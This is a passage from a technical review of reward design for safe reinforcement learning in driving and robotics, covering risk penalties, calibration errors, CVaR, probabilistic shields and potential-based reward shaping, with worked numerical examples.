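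|---|---|---|
| Brake as hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Combined system, policy trained with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Combined system, policy trained with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The forward simulation matters most when the policy is poor. In a separate test with a partly trained policy, the policy alone crashed less often than constant braking (75% against 85%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). The combined system lowered the crash rate to 60% and average harm to 7.4. The researchers did not train a version without the risk penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

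*REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, training a policy to park from camera images with two risk terms. One predicts the car's path over the next half-second and penalises the fraction of it that would be in collision. A fraction of 0.8 means that 80% of the path overlaps an obstacle, so it measures severity, not likelihood. The other term rates the clearance D at each moment as √(D/1 metre), capped at 1, and penalises the drop in this rating from the start of the action to its tightest point. Moving from 1 metre of clearance to 25 centimetres gives a penalty of 0.5.

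| Reward | Successful parking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk terms | 83.5% | 11.5% |
| Without the predicted-path term | 77.0% | 15.0% |
| Without the clearance term | 73.5% | 16.5% |

Both terms seem to help, but each row covers 200 attempts, so the differences are 7 and 10 collisions and could be partly chance. Collisions rose further, to 20%, when Li and colleagues removed a bonus unrelated to risk, given for reaching a position from which a conventional planner can finish the manoeuvre. On a real car, with 20 attempts at each of five sites, collision rates ranged from 5% to 25%. Li and colleagues note that their penalties don't formally guarantee safety.

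*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language instead of geometry to estimate risk. A vision-language model compares an overhead view of the traffic with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other two cars that have collided. The safety score is half the similarity to the clear-road sentence minus half the similarity to the collision sentence. When an object detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal, a larger model looks at recent camera frames and describes the danger, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The system then compares the camera image with that description and with the clear-road sentence, and adds the difference between the two similarities to the score.

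The system then converts the score into a target speed. It limits the score to the range from −0.1 to 0.2, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the maximum speed, so a score of 0.05 gives a target of half the maximum speed. The agent receives more reward the closer its speed is to the target. A pedestrian lowers the target only if the image resembles the description of danger more than it resembles the clear-road sentence. The method does not match scores to specific crash frequencies.

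During training in the CARLA simulator, 19% of the agent's episodes ended in a collision, against 41% for an earlier system that used only the fixed sentences. The agent also drove further, 1,347 metres per episode against 807. Per kilometre, the two systems crashed about equally often, 1.6 times against 1.5. Some rival agents had far lower collision rates because they barely moved. One crashed in 2% of episodes but averaged 1.5 kilometres per hour. Huang, Sheng and colleagues report that their agent kept its collision rate low when they removed the explicit collision penalty, which suggests that the similarity score contains information about danger even though it isn't a probability.

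### Contrastive risk prediction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train simulated robots to move without falling over, and a fall ends the episode. They aim to estimate the actual probability that taking action a in state s leads to a fall, written p(y = 1 | s, a).

An ordinary classifier would need examples of safe pairs as well as unsafe ones. Unsafe examples are easy to find after a fall, but a pair that has not led to a fall so far might still do so later. Zhang and Guo avoid the problem by comparing pairs from episodes that ended in a fall with pairs from all episodes. The classifier's target output is

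F(s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / [ p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) + p(s, a) ]

and Bayes' theorem turns it into the probability they want:

p(y = 1 | s, a) = F / (1 − F)

Suppose 10% of episodes end in a fall, and one pair makes up 0.1% of all recorded pairs but 0.4% of those in falling episodes. The probability of a fall after that pair is 0.004 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 0.4. The classifier's output F should be 0.0004 / 0.0014, or about 0.286, and F / (1 − F) again gives 0.4. Zhang and Guo cap F at 0.5 so that this ratio cannot exceed 1.

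The calculation works only if training gives the falling examples their proper weight, here 10%. If the program draws equal numbers from both groups and leaves out the weight, the ratio is 4, ten times too high, and the limit reduces it to 1. The published algorithm does not state how many examples of each kind it draws. It also stores only the last pair before each fall as an unsafe example, although the definition covers every pair in a falling episode. The classifier will therefore tend to recognise imminent falls more than those still many steps away.

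Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The robot takes an action, and the classifier estimates the risk p of that action.
2. The algorithm stores the step with the shaped reward r − λp.
3. If the estimated risk of the next action exceeds a threshold η, which is 0.9 in the experiments, the episode stops before the robot can fall.
4. If the robot falls anyway, the algorithm adds the last pair to the unsafe examples and, if necessary, raises λ.
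5. Both the classifier and the policy train on the stored data.

To choose λ, Zhang and Guo prove a lower bound. They assume that in an episode that ends in a fall after H steps, the risk rises in a straight line from p₀ at the start to 1 at the fall. It then crosses η after about T = H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps, rounded down. If the ordinary reward always lies between r_min and r_max, the bound is

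λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [ η γᵀ (1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ) ]

Without discounting, a falling episode can earn at most H(r_max − r_min) more than a safe one of the same length. It spends H − T steps above the threshold and loses at least λη at each of them, so the penalty outweighs the largest possible gain if λη(H − T) > H(r_max − r_min). With H = 100, p₀ = 0, η = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ must exceed 11.1, or 18.2 with γ = 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 with the same discount would reduce this minimum to 5.3, because more of the episode would lie above the threshold.

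The proof applies the risk penalty only to the episode that ends in a fall, and it compares only episodes of equal length. The shaped reward applies the penalty to both episodes, and a fall stops it from accumulating. Suppose λ = 12, each step earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. A robot that falls after 10 steps, with estimated risk that rises from 0 to 0.9 and totals 4.5, has a shaped return of 10 − 12 × 4.5 = −44. A robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps, but whose risk the classifier wrongly estimates at 0.2 throughout, has a return of 1,000 × (1 − 12 × 0.2) = −1,400. The robot therefore gets a higher return by falling quickly, even though λ satisfies the bound.

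Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs of a million steps each, and plotted return against the number of falls during training. It did much better than two other methods that learn without a model of the robot's dynamics. Compared with a method that learns such a model, it did slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. Zhang and Guo did not separate the effect of the penalty from that of stopping episodes early, or check whether the predicted probabilities matched how often the robots actually fell.

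### What the penalty adds up to

Suppose p̂ is a calibrated probability that the car crashes at the current step. Adding these probabilities over an episode, and averaging over many episodes, gives the expected number of crashes. Since a crash ends the episode, this is also the probability that an episode ends in a crash. Without discounting, therefore,

expected shaped return = expected true return − λ × (probability of a crash)

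This is the same as adding λ to the crash penalty. At the junction, crossing a wide gap is worth 7.8. With λ = 20, the risk penalty subtracts 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, leaving 7.4. Raising the crash penalty from 100 to 120 also gives 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 120 = 7.4. For a narrow gap, both methods give −16.

A calibrated risk penalty therefore changes the objective by a known amount. Here the change is too small to alter the best policy, and the penalty makes that policy easier to learn. If an agent happens to cross its first few narrow gaps without crashing, the penalty lowers its average reward for those crossings from 10 to 10 − 4 = 6. Waiting for a wide gap is worth up to 7.2 under the shaped reward, so the agent learns to wait without having to crash first.

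The result is different if p̂ is the probability of a crash within the next H steps and the agent still loses λp̂ at every step. The same crash then counts towards the estimate at each of the H steps before it. With H = 5 and λ = 20, a crash that is certain from five steps away subtracts 20 from the reward at every step, or 100 in total. A designer who expected λ to add 20 points to the crash penalty has doubled that penalty instead.

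The excess penalty also varies. A crash at the first step of an episode is penalized only once, while one at the fifth step or later can be penalized five times. As with a fixed rule penalty, shorter time steps also raise the total unless the designer lowers λ to match. If the estimate covers any later fall, as in Zhang and Guo's definition, the total penalty for a fall can reach λ times the length of the episode. This is why a quick fall lost so little reward in the robot example.

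Dividing λ by H corrects the total penalty for a crash when the estimate covers it for all H steps. Another remedy is to penalize increases in danger instead of danger itself. The clearance term used by Li and colleagues does this, so a car that stays 10 centimetres from a wall receives no further penalty. That term gives no reward when the car moves away. Rewarding decreases in risk as well as penalizing increases turns the risk estimate into a potential, the basis of the shaping method in the next section.

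### When the estimate is wrong

Errors in the risk estimate matter most when the policy learns from the estimate instead of from observed crashes. A designer might choose this because real crashes are unacceptable, or it may happen unintentionally. In Zhang and Guo's published algorithm, a fall ends the loop before the program stores that step for policy training, so the policy learns about falls only through the estimated risk.

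At the junction, the car gets a reward of 10 − 110p̂ for crossing, whether or not it crashes. If the estimate p̂ is correct, this reward equals the true expected return. The table shows what the car learns from incorrect estimates.

| Estimated risk, wide and narrow | Apparent value of crossing | What the car learns | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.20 (correct) | 7.8 and −12 | Cross in a wide gap | 7.7 |
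| 0.02 and 0.02 | 7.8 and 7.8 | Cross at once | −2.1 |
| 0.11 and 0.11 | −2.1 and −2.1 | Cross at once | −2.1 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | −12 and −12 | Never cross | −5.0 |

In the second row, the car crosses narrow gaps because it estimates their value at 7.8, when the true value is −12. More training does not help because observed crashes do not affect the reward. If the designer keeps the −100 for observed crashes and adds the risk penalty with λ = 20, crossing a narrow gap is worth −12.4 despite the same error, and the car learns to wait.

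The third row shows that calibration is not enough. If the car crosses wide and narrow gaps equally often, 11% of crossings end in a crash, so an estimate of 0.11 for every crossing passes the counting test. But the car cannot use that estimate to choose between gaps. A useful estimate also has to separate safe actions from dangerous ones, and the designer should run the counting test separately for different kinds of situation.

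Training steers the agent towards actions whose risk the model underestimates, because their reward is higher than it should be. Suppose ten equally useful manoeuvres each have a true crash probability of 0.05, and the model rates five at 0.02 and five at 0.08. The model's average estimate is exactly right, but an agent penalised for estimated risk will choose only from the first five. Every manoeuvre it performs is then two and a half times as dangerous as the model estimates. The more actions the agent can choose from, the more likely it is to find one whose risk the model greatly underestimates.

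If the classifier keeps learning, crashes will eventually correct these underestimates. Overestimates are more likely to persist, because the agent avoids actions that look risky and collects no evidence about them. Stopping an episode when the estimated risk is high likewise prevents the agent from collecting that evidence. A classifier that starts out calibrated can also lose calibration as the policy improves, because the risk over several steps depends on what the agent does next. If it was fitted to the falls of an unskilled early policy, it will overestimate the risk for a skilled policy in the same state.

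### Optimising the worst outcomes

A risk penalty is averaged over outcomes, so enough good outcomes can make up for a rare disaster. A designer who cares more about the disasters can instead optimise conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%.

If the car crosses only in wide gaps, 2% of episodes end in a crash. The worst 5% of episodes are therefore the 2% that crash and another 3% that end safely. Their average return, ignoring the small penalty for waiting, is (0.02 × −100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −34.

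| Policy | All episodes | Worst 20% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross only in a wide gap | 7.7 | −1 | −34 |
| Cross at the first step, whatever the gap | −2.1 | −50.5 | −100 |
| Never cross | −5.0 | −5 | −5 |

Crossing in a wide gap is still the best of the three policies on the worst 20% of episodes, but never crossing is best on the worst 5%. The switch comes at about 15%, so the designer's choice of fraction determines whether the car crosses at all. For a risk penalty to make never crossing the best policy, λ would have to exceed 635, which would raise the total penalty for a crash to more than 735.

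A single crash probability counts a scrape and a high-speed impact equally, whereas conditional value at risk is calculated from returns, so it reflects severity whenever the reward does. But it requires estimating the distribution of returns, including the rare worst outcomes, where data are scarcest. It also does not protect against a faulty risk model. If simulated narrow gaps cause crashes only 2% of the time, the worst simulated episodes will look as mild as those in wide gaps.

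### Using probabilities to filter actions

A risk estimate can also influence the choice of action without changing the reward. A system that blocks unsafe actions is called a shield. Most shields classify each action as either safe or unsafe, so they have to turn uncertain sensor readings into definite facts. For example, such a shield would treat a 60% chance of fire in the next square as a fire and a 40% chance as no fire.

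Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities. The designer writes safety rules in a logic program, and neural networks supply the chance that each relevant fact is true. In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

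new probability of a = (old probability of a) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy in state s. If the policy accelerates half the time, the weight on accelerating falls from 0.5 to 0.14 before rescaling.

The shield discourages risky actions without forbidding them. Suppose the car at the junction crosses narrow gaps 50% of the time. If crossing is safe with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 1, the shield lowers the chance of crossing only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If the policy always crosses, the shield has no effect, because the policy gives waiting no probability for the shield to scale up. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective, −log P(safe | s), calculated for the shielded policy. It is zero when the policy is certain to be safe and grows as the policy becomes riskier. This term works like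 a risk penalty and also needs a weight, with the best values generally between 0.1 and 1.

They tested the method on two grid games and a car-racing game. With imperfect sensors that were over 99% accurate, it had 51% fewer safety violations than an agent with no shield and 24.5% fewer than one with a rejecting shield, with slightly higher returns than both. Using the shield and the extra term together was safer than using either alone. In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's momentum, so an action could pass the safety test and still carry the car off the track.

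Looking further ahead helps with such delayed dangers but takes much more computation. In a game with moving ghosts, extending the safety calculation from one step to three reduced the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly raised the return. The time for one evaluation rose from 0.01 seconds at one step to 0.66 seconds at three and 27 seconds at four.

Filters and penalties fail in different ways when the risk estimate is wrong. Suppose a strict filter at the junction blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.1, and the reward still includes −100 for each observed crash. If the model estimates the risk of narrow gaps at 0.02, the filter lets the car cross them, but the car learns from the crashes not to. If the model estimates the risk of wide gaps at 0.20, the filter blocks every crossing, so the car cannot learn that the estimate is too high. With a risk penalty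 of λ = 20 instead, the value of crossing a wide gap would fall from 7.8 to 3.8, and the car would still cross.

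## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus for every step towards a goal can reward an agent for moving in a loop, as the earlier grid world showed. In an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent moves along a row of four positions to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1 and each forward step adds a bonus of 3, so going forward and back yields 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent does best by repeating this forever. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got stuck in the same kind of loop.

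The remedy is to subtract on a backward step the bonus that the forward step added. Each position is assigned a number, its potential, which is 0 at the first position and rises to 3, 6 and 9 at the next three. At each step the agent receives the true reward plus the change in potential. A forward step still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward step now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore earns −2 in total, the same as without the bonus.

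Discounting complicates this slightly. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gains 10 for moving to a better state and loses 10 for moving back one step later still makes a profit, because the later loss counts as only 9. The formula therefore discounts the potential of the new state:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one and Φ the potential. Moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 10 now earns 9, and moving back loses 10, which counts as 9 after discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a shaping reward of this form does not change which policies are best, for any potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* adds only the condition that the potential must be bounded.

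### Why the ranking of actions survives

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the true reward, with E for the expected value over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again inside the maximum, which is allowed because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

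Writing Q̂ for Q − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for a task with reward r + F. It has only one solution when γ is less than 1, so Q̂ must be the action values of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the action with the highest value stays the same. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end of the task and that the final state has a potential of zero.

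The same subtraction works for any policy. If a policy's expected return is 0.5 below the best under the true reward, it is also 0.5 below the best under the shaped reward. This matters because deep reinforcement learning rarely finds the exact best policy, and a guarantee about only the best policy would not cover one that is nearly as good.

### Other changes that are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without the potential-based form will, for some environment and true reward, make a worse policy the best one. Only potential-based shaping is therefore safe for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in a particular task. The bonus for waiting at the line was not a change in potential, since the car earned it again at every step, but any bonus below 0.1 left the best policy unchanged.

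Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a known environment. A new reward R₂ keeps the same best policies if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that every action satisfies

E[ R₂ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were best under the original reward. Ψ is the value function of the new task.

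At the junction, ignoring the time limit, a waiting bonus of 0.05 makes the net reward for waiting −0.05. If Ψ is 7.8 for a wide gap and 7.7 for a narrow one, its average is 7.75. Crossing a wide gap is worth 7.8 and waiting in a narrow gap is worth −0.05 + 7.75 = 7.7, so both original choices give equality. Waiting in a wide gap is worth 7.7 and crossing a narrow one −12, both less than Ψ, as the condition requires. With a bonus of 0.2, equality for the original choices requires Ψ to be 7.8 for a wide gap and 8.0 for a narrow one. The condition then fails because waiting in a wide gap is worth 0.1 + 7.9 = 8.0, which exceeds 7.8.

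To apply this test, the designer must already know the best actions, which training is meant to find. A less demanding change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. The earlier reward of 10 − 110p̂ for every crossing did this by giving −12 for each narrow gap instead of +10 or −100. Action values stay the same, so the best policy does too. However, this is guaranteed only if p̂ is right, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even if the potential is wrong.

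Some algorithms, including SAC, train a policy to stay partly random while favouring the better actions. Fewer reward changes preserve such a policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that only redistribution, potential-based shaping and combinations of the two leave it exactly the same. Even doubling every reward alters it. If a policy chooses between two actions in proportion to e^Q and their values differ by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time. After doubling, the values differ by 2 and it picks the better one 88% of the time.

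### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, including useless ones. The most helpful is the value function of the true task, because the agent then no longer needs to look ahead. Early in an episode at the junction, a wide gap is worth 7.8 and a narrow one 7.6. With these numbers as potentials and zero once the car has crossed, the expected shaped rewards are:

| Action | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
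|---|---|---|
| Cross | 7.8 − 7.8 = 0 | −12 − 7.6 = −19.6 |
| Wait | −0.1 + 7.7 − 7.8 = −0.2 | −0.1 + 7.7 − 7.6 = 0 |

The best action in each state has an expected reward of 0 and the other action has a negative expected reward, so the agent can choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards.

A designer who knew the value function would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess at it. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so an agent heading for the goal gained about 0.8 cells per step. This suggested the potential

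Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. Eight cells from the goal, Φ₀ is −10, the estimated return from there. They compared learning with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping.

A second version of the grid had four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Here distance to the goal is a poor guide, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. Their potential counted progress instead:

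Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t estimates the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state has to include the flags already collected, just as the stopping rule needed a record of whether the car had stopped. Ng and colleagues concluded that potentials of both kinds can substantially shorten learning.

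According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of how much potential-based shaping speeds up learning used grid worlds or systems with few variables, while robotics researchers mostly used ordinary shaping terms, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

### Potentials as starting estimates

A learner that stores its action values in a table can get the same benefit by adding the potential Φ(s) to its initial values instead of receiving a shaping reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the true reward. Given the same experience, both make identical updates to their tables.

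Each learner corrects an error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Both errors contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first because this is the learner's shaping reward and the second because Φ is part of the learner's estimates for the new and old states. The errors are equal at the first update, so the tables change by the same amount, and the same is true at every later update. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values behaves identically in both learners.

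A potential acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. This is why a wrong potential can be harmless in the long run and still ruin a training run of realistic length. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high avoid this, because the agent tries something else whenever a result is worse than estimated.

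A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the designer cannot fill in the starting values directly. The closest equivalent is to add Φ(s) to the network's output. The network then only has to learn the difference between the true action values and the potential, and its errors are the same as with the shaping reward. Wiewiora suggests that potentials may be most useful when a learner can represent states only crudely, since the potential can be any function of the state, including one the learner could not represent.

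Standard parts of a deep learning program can also break the guarantee. Many programs clip rewards to a fixed range so that large values do not destabilise training. Suppose a program clips the shaping reward to between −1 and 1, and the potential rises by 1 on each of five steps and then falls by 5 in one step. The agent gains 5 and loses only 1, so it can again profit by repeating the loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold under such features of modern training, including reward rescaling and the reuse of stored experience.

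### Scale and offset

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, followed the equivalence further and asked which potentials help at the start of training. Suppose every action value starts at the same number, Q_init. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises if

r + F > (1 − γ) × Q_init

and falls if the left side is smaller. A useful potential makes the estimate rise after a step in the right direction and fall after other steps. Whether this happens depends on the true reward and the initial estimates as well as the potential.

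They show how much this can matter on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value function, the best possible potential. Even so, an agent whose estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to learn the route in 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to become stable. The most reliable starting value was slightly off zero. They report it as 0.01, but their argument calls for a value just below zero, so that the first correct action in each state immediately has the highest estimate.

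Making the potential larger does not fix a mismatch. Entering the goal gives a shaped reward of r_goal − Φ(s), since the final state has zero potential. If the goal is worth 1 and the state next to it has a potential of 5, the final step earns −4, so it looks like a mistake at first. For a task that gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with estimates starting at 0, the potential must stay between 0 and 1.

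Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state works better. A constant of b/(γ − 1) raises the shaped reward by b on every step except the last. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, setting b to 1 cancels this penalty, so the sign of the shaped reward again depends on whether the agent is making progress. Müller and Kudenko tested this in another grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When steps carried no penalty, only agents with the matching constant learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

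With a reward of −1 per step, some of the five runs using the matching offset succeeded very quickly and others never succeeded. With γ = 0.95, an offset of b = 1 lowers the potentials by 20, so the agent receives about 20 when the episode ends and the potential rises to zero. It received the same amount when an unfinished episode was stopped after 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the spot where an earlier episode had run out of time.

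The offset also mattered for DQN. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only offsets of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task, and 1 worked better. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, offsets of 0 or below beat training without shaping, but with a positive offset the agent hardly learned. These are small tasks that DQN can often handle, and the network's estimates for unvisited states drift during training, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

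Discounting can also give shaping rewards the wrong sign when the potential is smooth. A common potential is minus the distance to the goal. At 200 metres with γ = 0.99, standing still earns 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2 per step, moving a metre further away earns about 1, and moving a metre closer earns about 3. The rewards are in the right order, but because they are all positive, an agent whose estimates start at zero may settle on the first choice it tries. With positive potentials, small improvements earn negative rewards. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives the wrong sign to some small changes. They used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, which makes the smallest correctly rewarded improvement the same everywhere, provided the offset also matches.

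### Where an episode ends

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over a whole episode. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, so everything in between cancels. If the episode goes from s₀ to s_N in N steps, then

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Unlike −Φ(s₀), the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can affect the agent's choices, because the agent can influence where and when the episode ends but not where it starts.

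In his counterexample, an agent can move to either of two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping from a starting potential of zero, moving to the first goal yields 1,000γ and moving to the second yields 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the goal with no reward. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the same difference in potential could then arise in the states just before the goals. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops reliably fixes the problem, because the agent then loses its accumulated potential on the last step.

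A time limit also counts as an ending if the learning algorithm expects no further reward after it. If such an episode stops after 50 steps in some ordinary state, that state's potential must be zero on that occasion, although it can keep its usual value in other episodes. Some programs stop an episode only for convenience and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. In that case the final state should keep its usual potential, because the shaped value estimate already has that potential subtracted from it.

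Adding a constant to every reward breaks the same rule in a task that ends, because the agent collects the constant more often in a longer episode. If the designer adds 0.2 to every reward at the junction, waiting earns 0.1 and crossing a wide gap is worth 8.0, so the car again waits until six steps remain before it crosses. Müller and Kudenko show that in a task without an end, adding a constant is equivalent to using a constant potential.

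The starting potential still affects comparisons between single episodes. If two episodes have the same true return, but one starts in a state with potential 0 and the other in a state with potential 9, the second has a shaped return 9 lower. For shaping to preserve these comparisons, Skalse and colleagues therefore require all starting states to have the same potential.

### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

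Driving advice often concerns an action, such as "brake now", and a potential that depends only on the state cannot express it directly. An extension from 2003 by Wiewiora and others gives each pair of state and action its own potential:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Shaping now lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. Suppose crossing is worth 7.8 and waiting 7.6, and the designer gives crossing a potential of 1 to encourage it. The shaped values are 6.8 and 7.6. Without the correction, the agent will wait, contrary to the advice.

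A potential may also change during training, for instance as the designer's model improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the program always subtracts the number it previously added. Suppose the agent enters a state when its potential is 5, and the program raises the potential to 8 before the agent leaves. The program should subtract 5 when the agent leaves, because it added 5 when the agent entered. Subtracting 8 would penalize the agent by an extra 3. The sum over an episode then still cancels, though the shaping is no longer equivalent to a set of initial values.

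Recent methods use this freedom to find the potential automatically. *APF+* (2025) learns one from data collected during training and applies it to games with complex visual input. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model and improves the potential throughout training. Invariance guarantees only that these changes do not bias the agent towards a worse final policy. Müller and Kudenko warn that a new potential may fit poorly with the values the agent has partly learned, which slows learning. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

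In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to go further and turn any advice at all into a potential. The designer writes an ordinary bonus, R_expert. While the agent trains, the program learns a second value function for the reward −R_expert and uses it as the potential. Once this function has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R_expert + γΦ(s′, a′)

so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_expert. The agent receives the designer's bonus in the form of a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and the best policy stays the same.

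Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Shaping lowers the action values by the current potential, not the initial one, and the current potential differs between actions. An agent that ignores this difference maximises the true reward plus the bonus. With the earlier bonus for waiting at the line, it would wait there just as long as if the designer had added the bonus directly to the reward.

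The original experiments missed this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on a 20-by-20 grid, where the advice rewarded moves towards the goal, and on a pole-balancing task. The agent learned faster with the advice in both, but bad advice could leave it with an inferior policy. Adding the missing correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards it at the start of training, gradually reducing the bias to zero. In their tests, this helped when the advice was good and did no lasting harm when it was misleading.

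### A rule and a risk estimate as potentials

The designer can turn the rule "stop at the line" into a potential by giving the state of standing at the line a potential of c. A car that drives up to the line gains c on arrival and loses it on leaving. At the junction the car starts at the line, so with no discounting it gains nothing by waiting and loses c once when it crosses. If time runs out first, the potential must fall to zero, so the car still loses c.

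The table shows what happens with c = 20 if the program follows this rule and if it forgets to charge the car at the time limit:

| Policy | True return | Correct shaping | No charge at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross only in a wide gap | 7.7 | −12.3 | −12.3 |
| Cross at the first step, whatever the gap | −2.1 | −22.1 | −22.1 |
| Never cross | −5.0 | −25.0 | −5.0 |

Correct shaping lowers every return by 20, so the order of the returns stays the same. With the error, a car that never moves keeps its 20 points, and staying put becomes the best policy. Any c above 12.8 has this effect. The mistake is easy to make because the program often handles time limits separately from the rest of the reward.

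With discounting, each step spent waiting at the line adds a charge of (1 − γ)c, which is 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and c = 20. But a longer wait also delays the final charge, which discounts it more heavily. The two effects cancel exactly, so the total discounted charge is c however long the car waits.

This removes the fault of the original waiting bonus, but it also prevents the potential from enforcing a stop. The earlier single bonus for stopping worked because the car kept it. If a potential rewards the car for having stopped, the car loses that reward by the end of the episode. A potential might therefore help the car discover that stopping lets it look for a better gap, but a legally required stop still belongs in the true reward.

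Let ρ(s) be the estimated chance that situation s ends in a crash, and let the potential be −λρ(s). Without discounting, the agent loses reward when the estimated risk rises and regains it when the risk falls. With λ = 20, a car loses 4 when its risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and regains 4 when the risk returns to 0.1. The ordinary risk penalty would subtract 6 for every step the car spent at 0.3. Under the parking system's one-sided clearance penalty, a car that had to squeeze past three pillars lost reward three times.

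Suppose the risk estimate reaches 0.9 just before a crash, so the potential is −18. The crash ends the episode and the potential returns to zero, which gives the car a shaping reward of +18. This reward only cancels the shaping penalties the car received as the risk rose, and the true penalty of −100 still applies. If a designer instead left the crashed state at a potential of −20, since the risk there is 1, the shaping rewards would add up to −20 in every episode that ends in a crash, apart from a constant set by the starting state. This would change the objective by raising the crash penalty from 100 to 120.

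If the designer does want a higher crash penalty, this is a good way to add one. Unlike the per-step risk penalty, it needs no calibration, because the estimates cancel out even when they are wrong, and the crash penalty rises by exactly λ.

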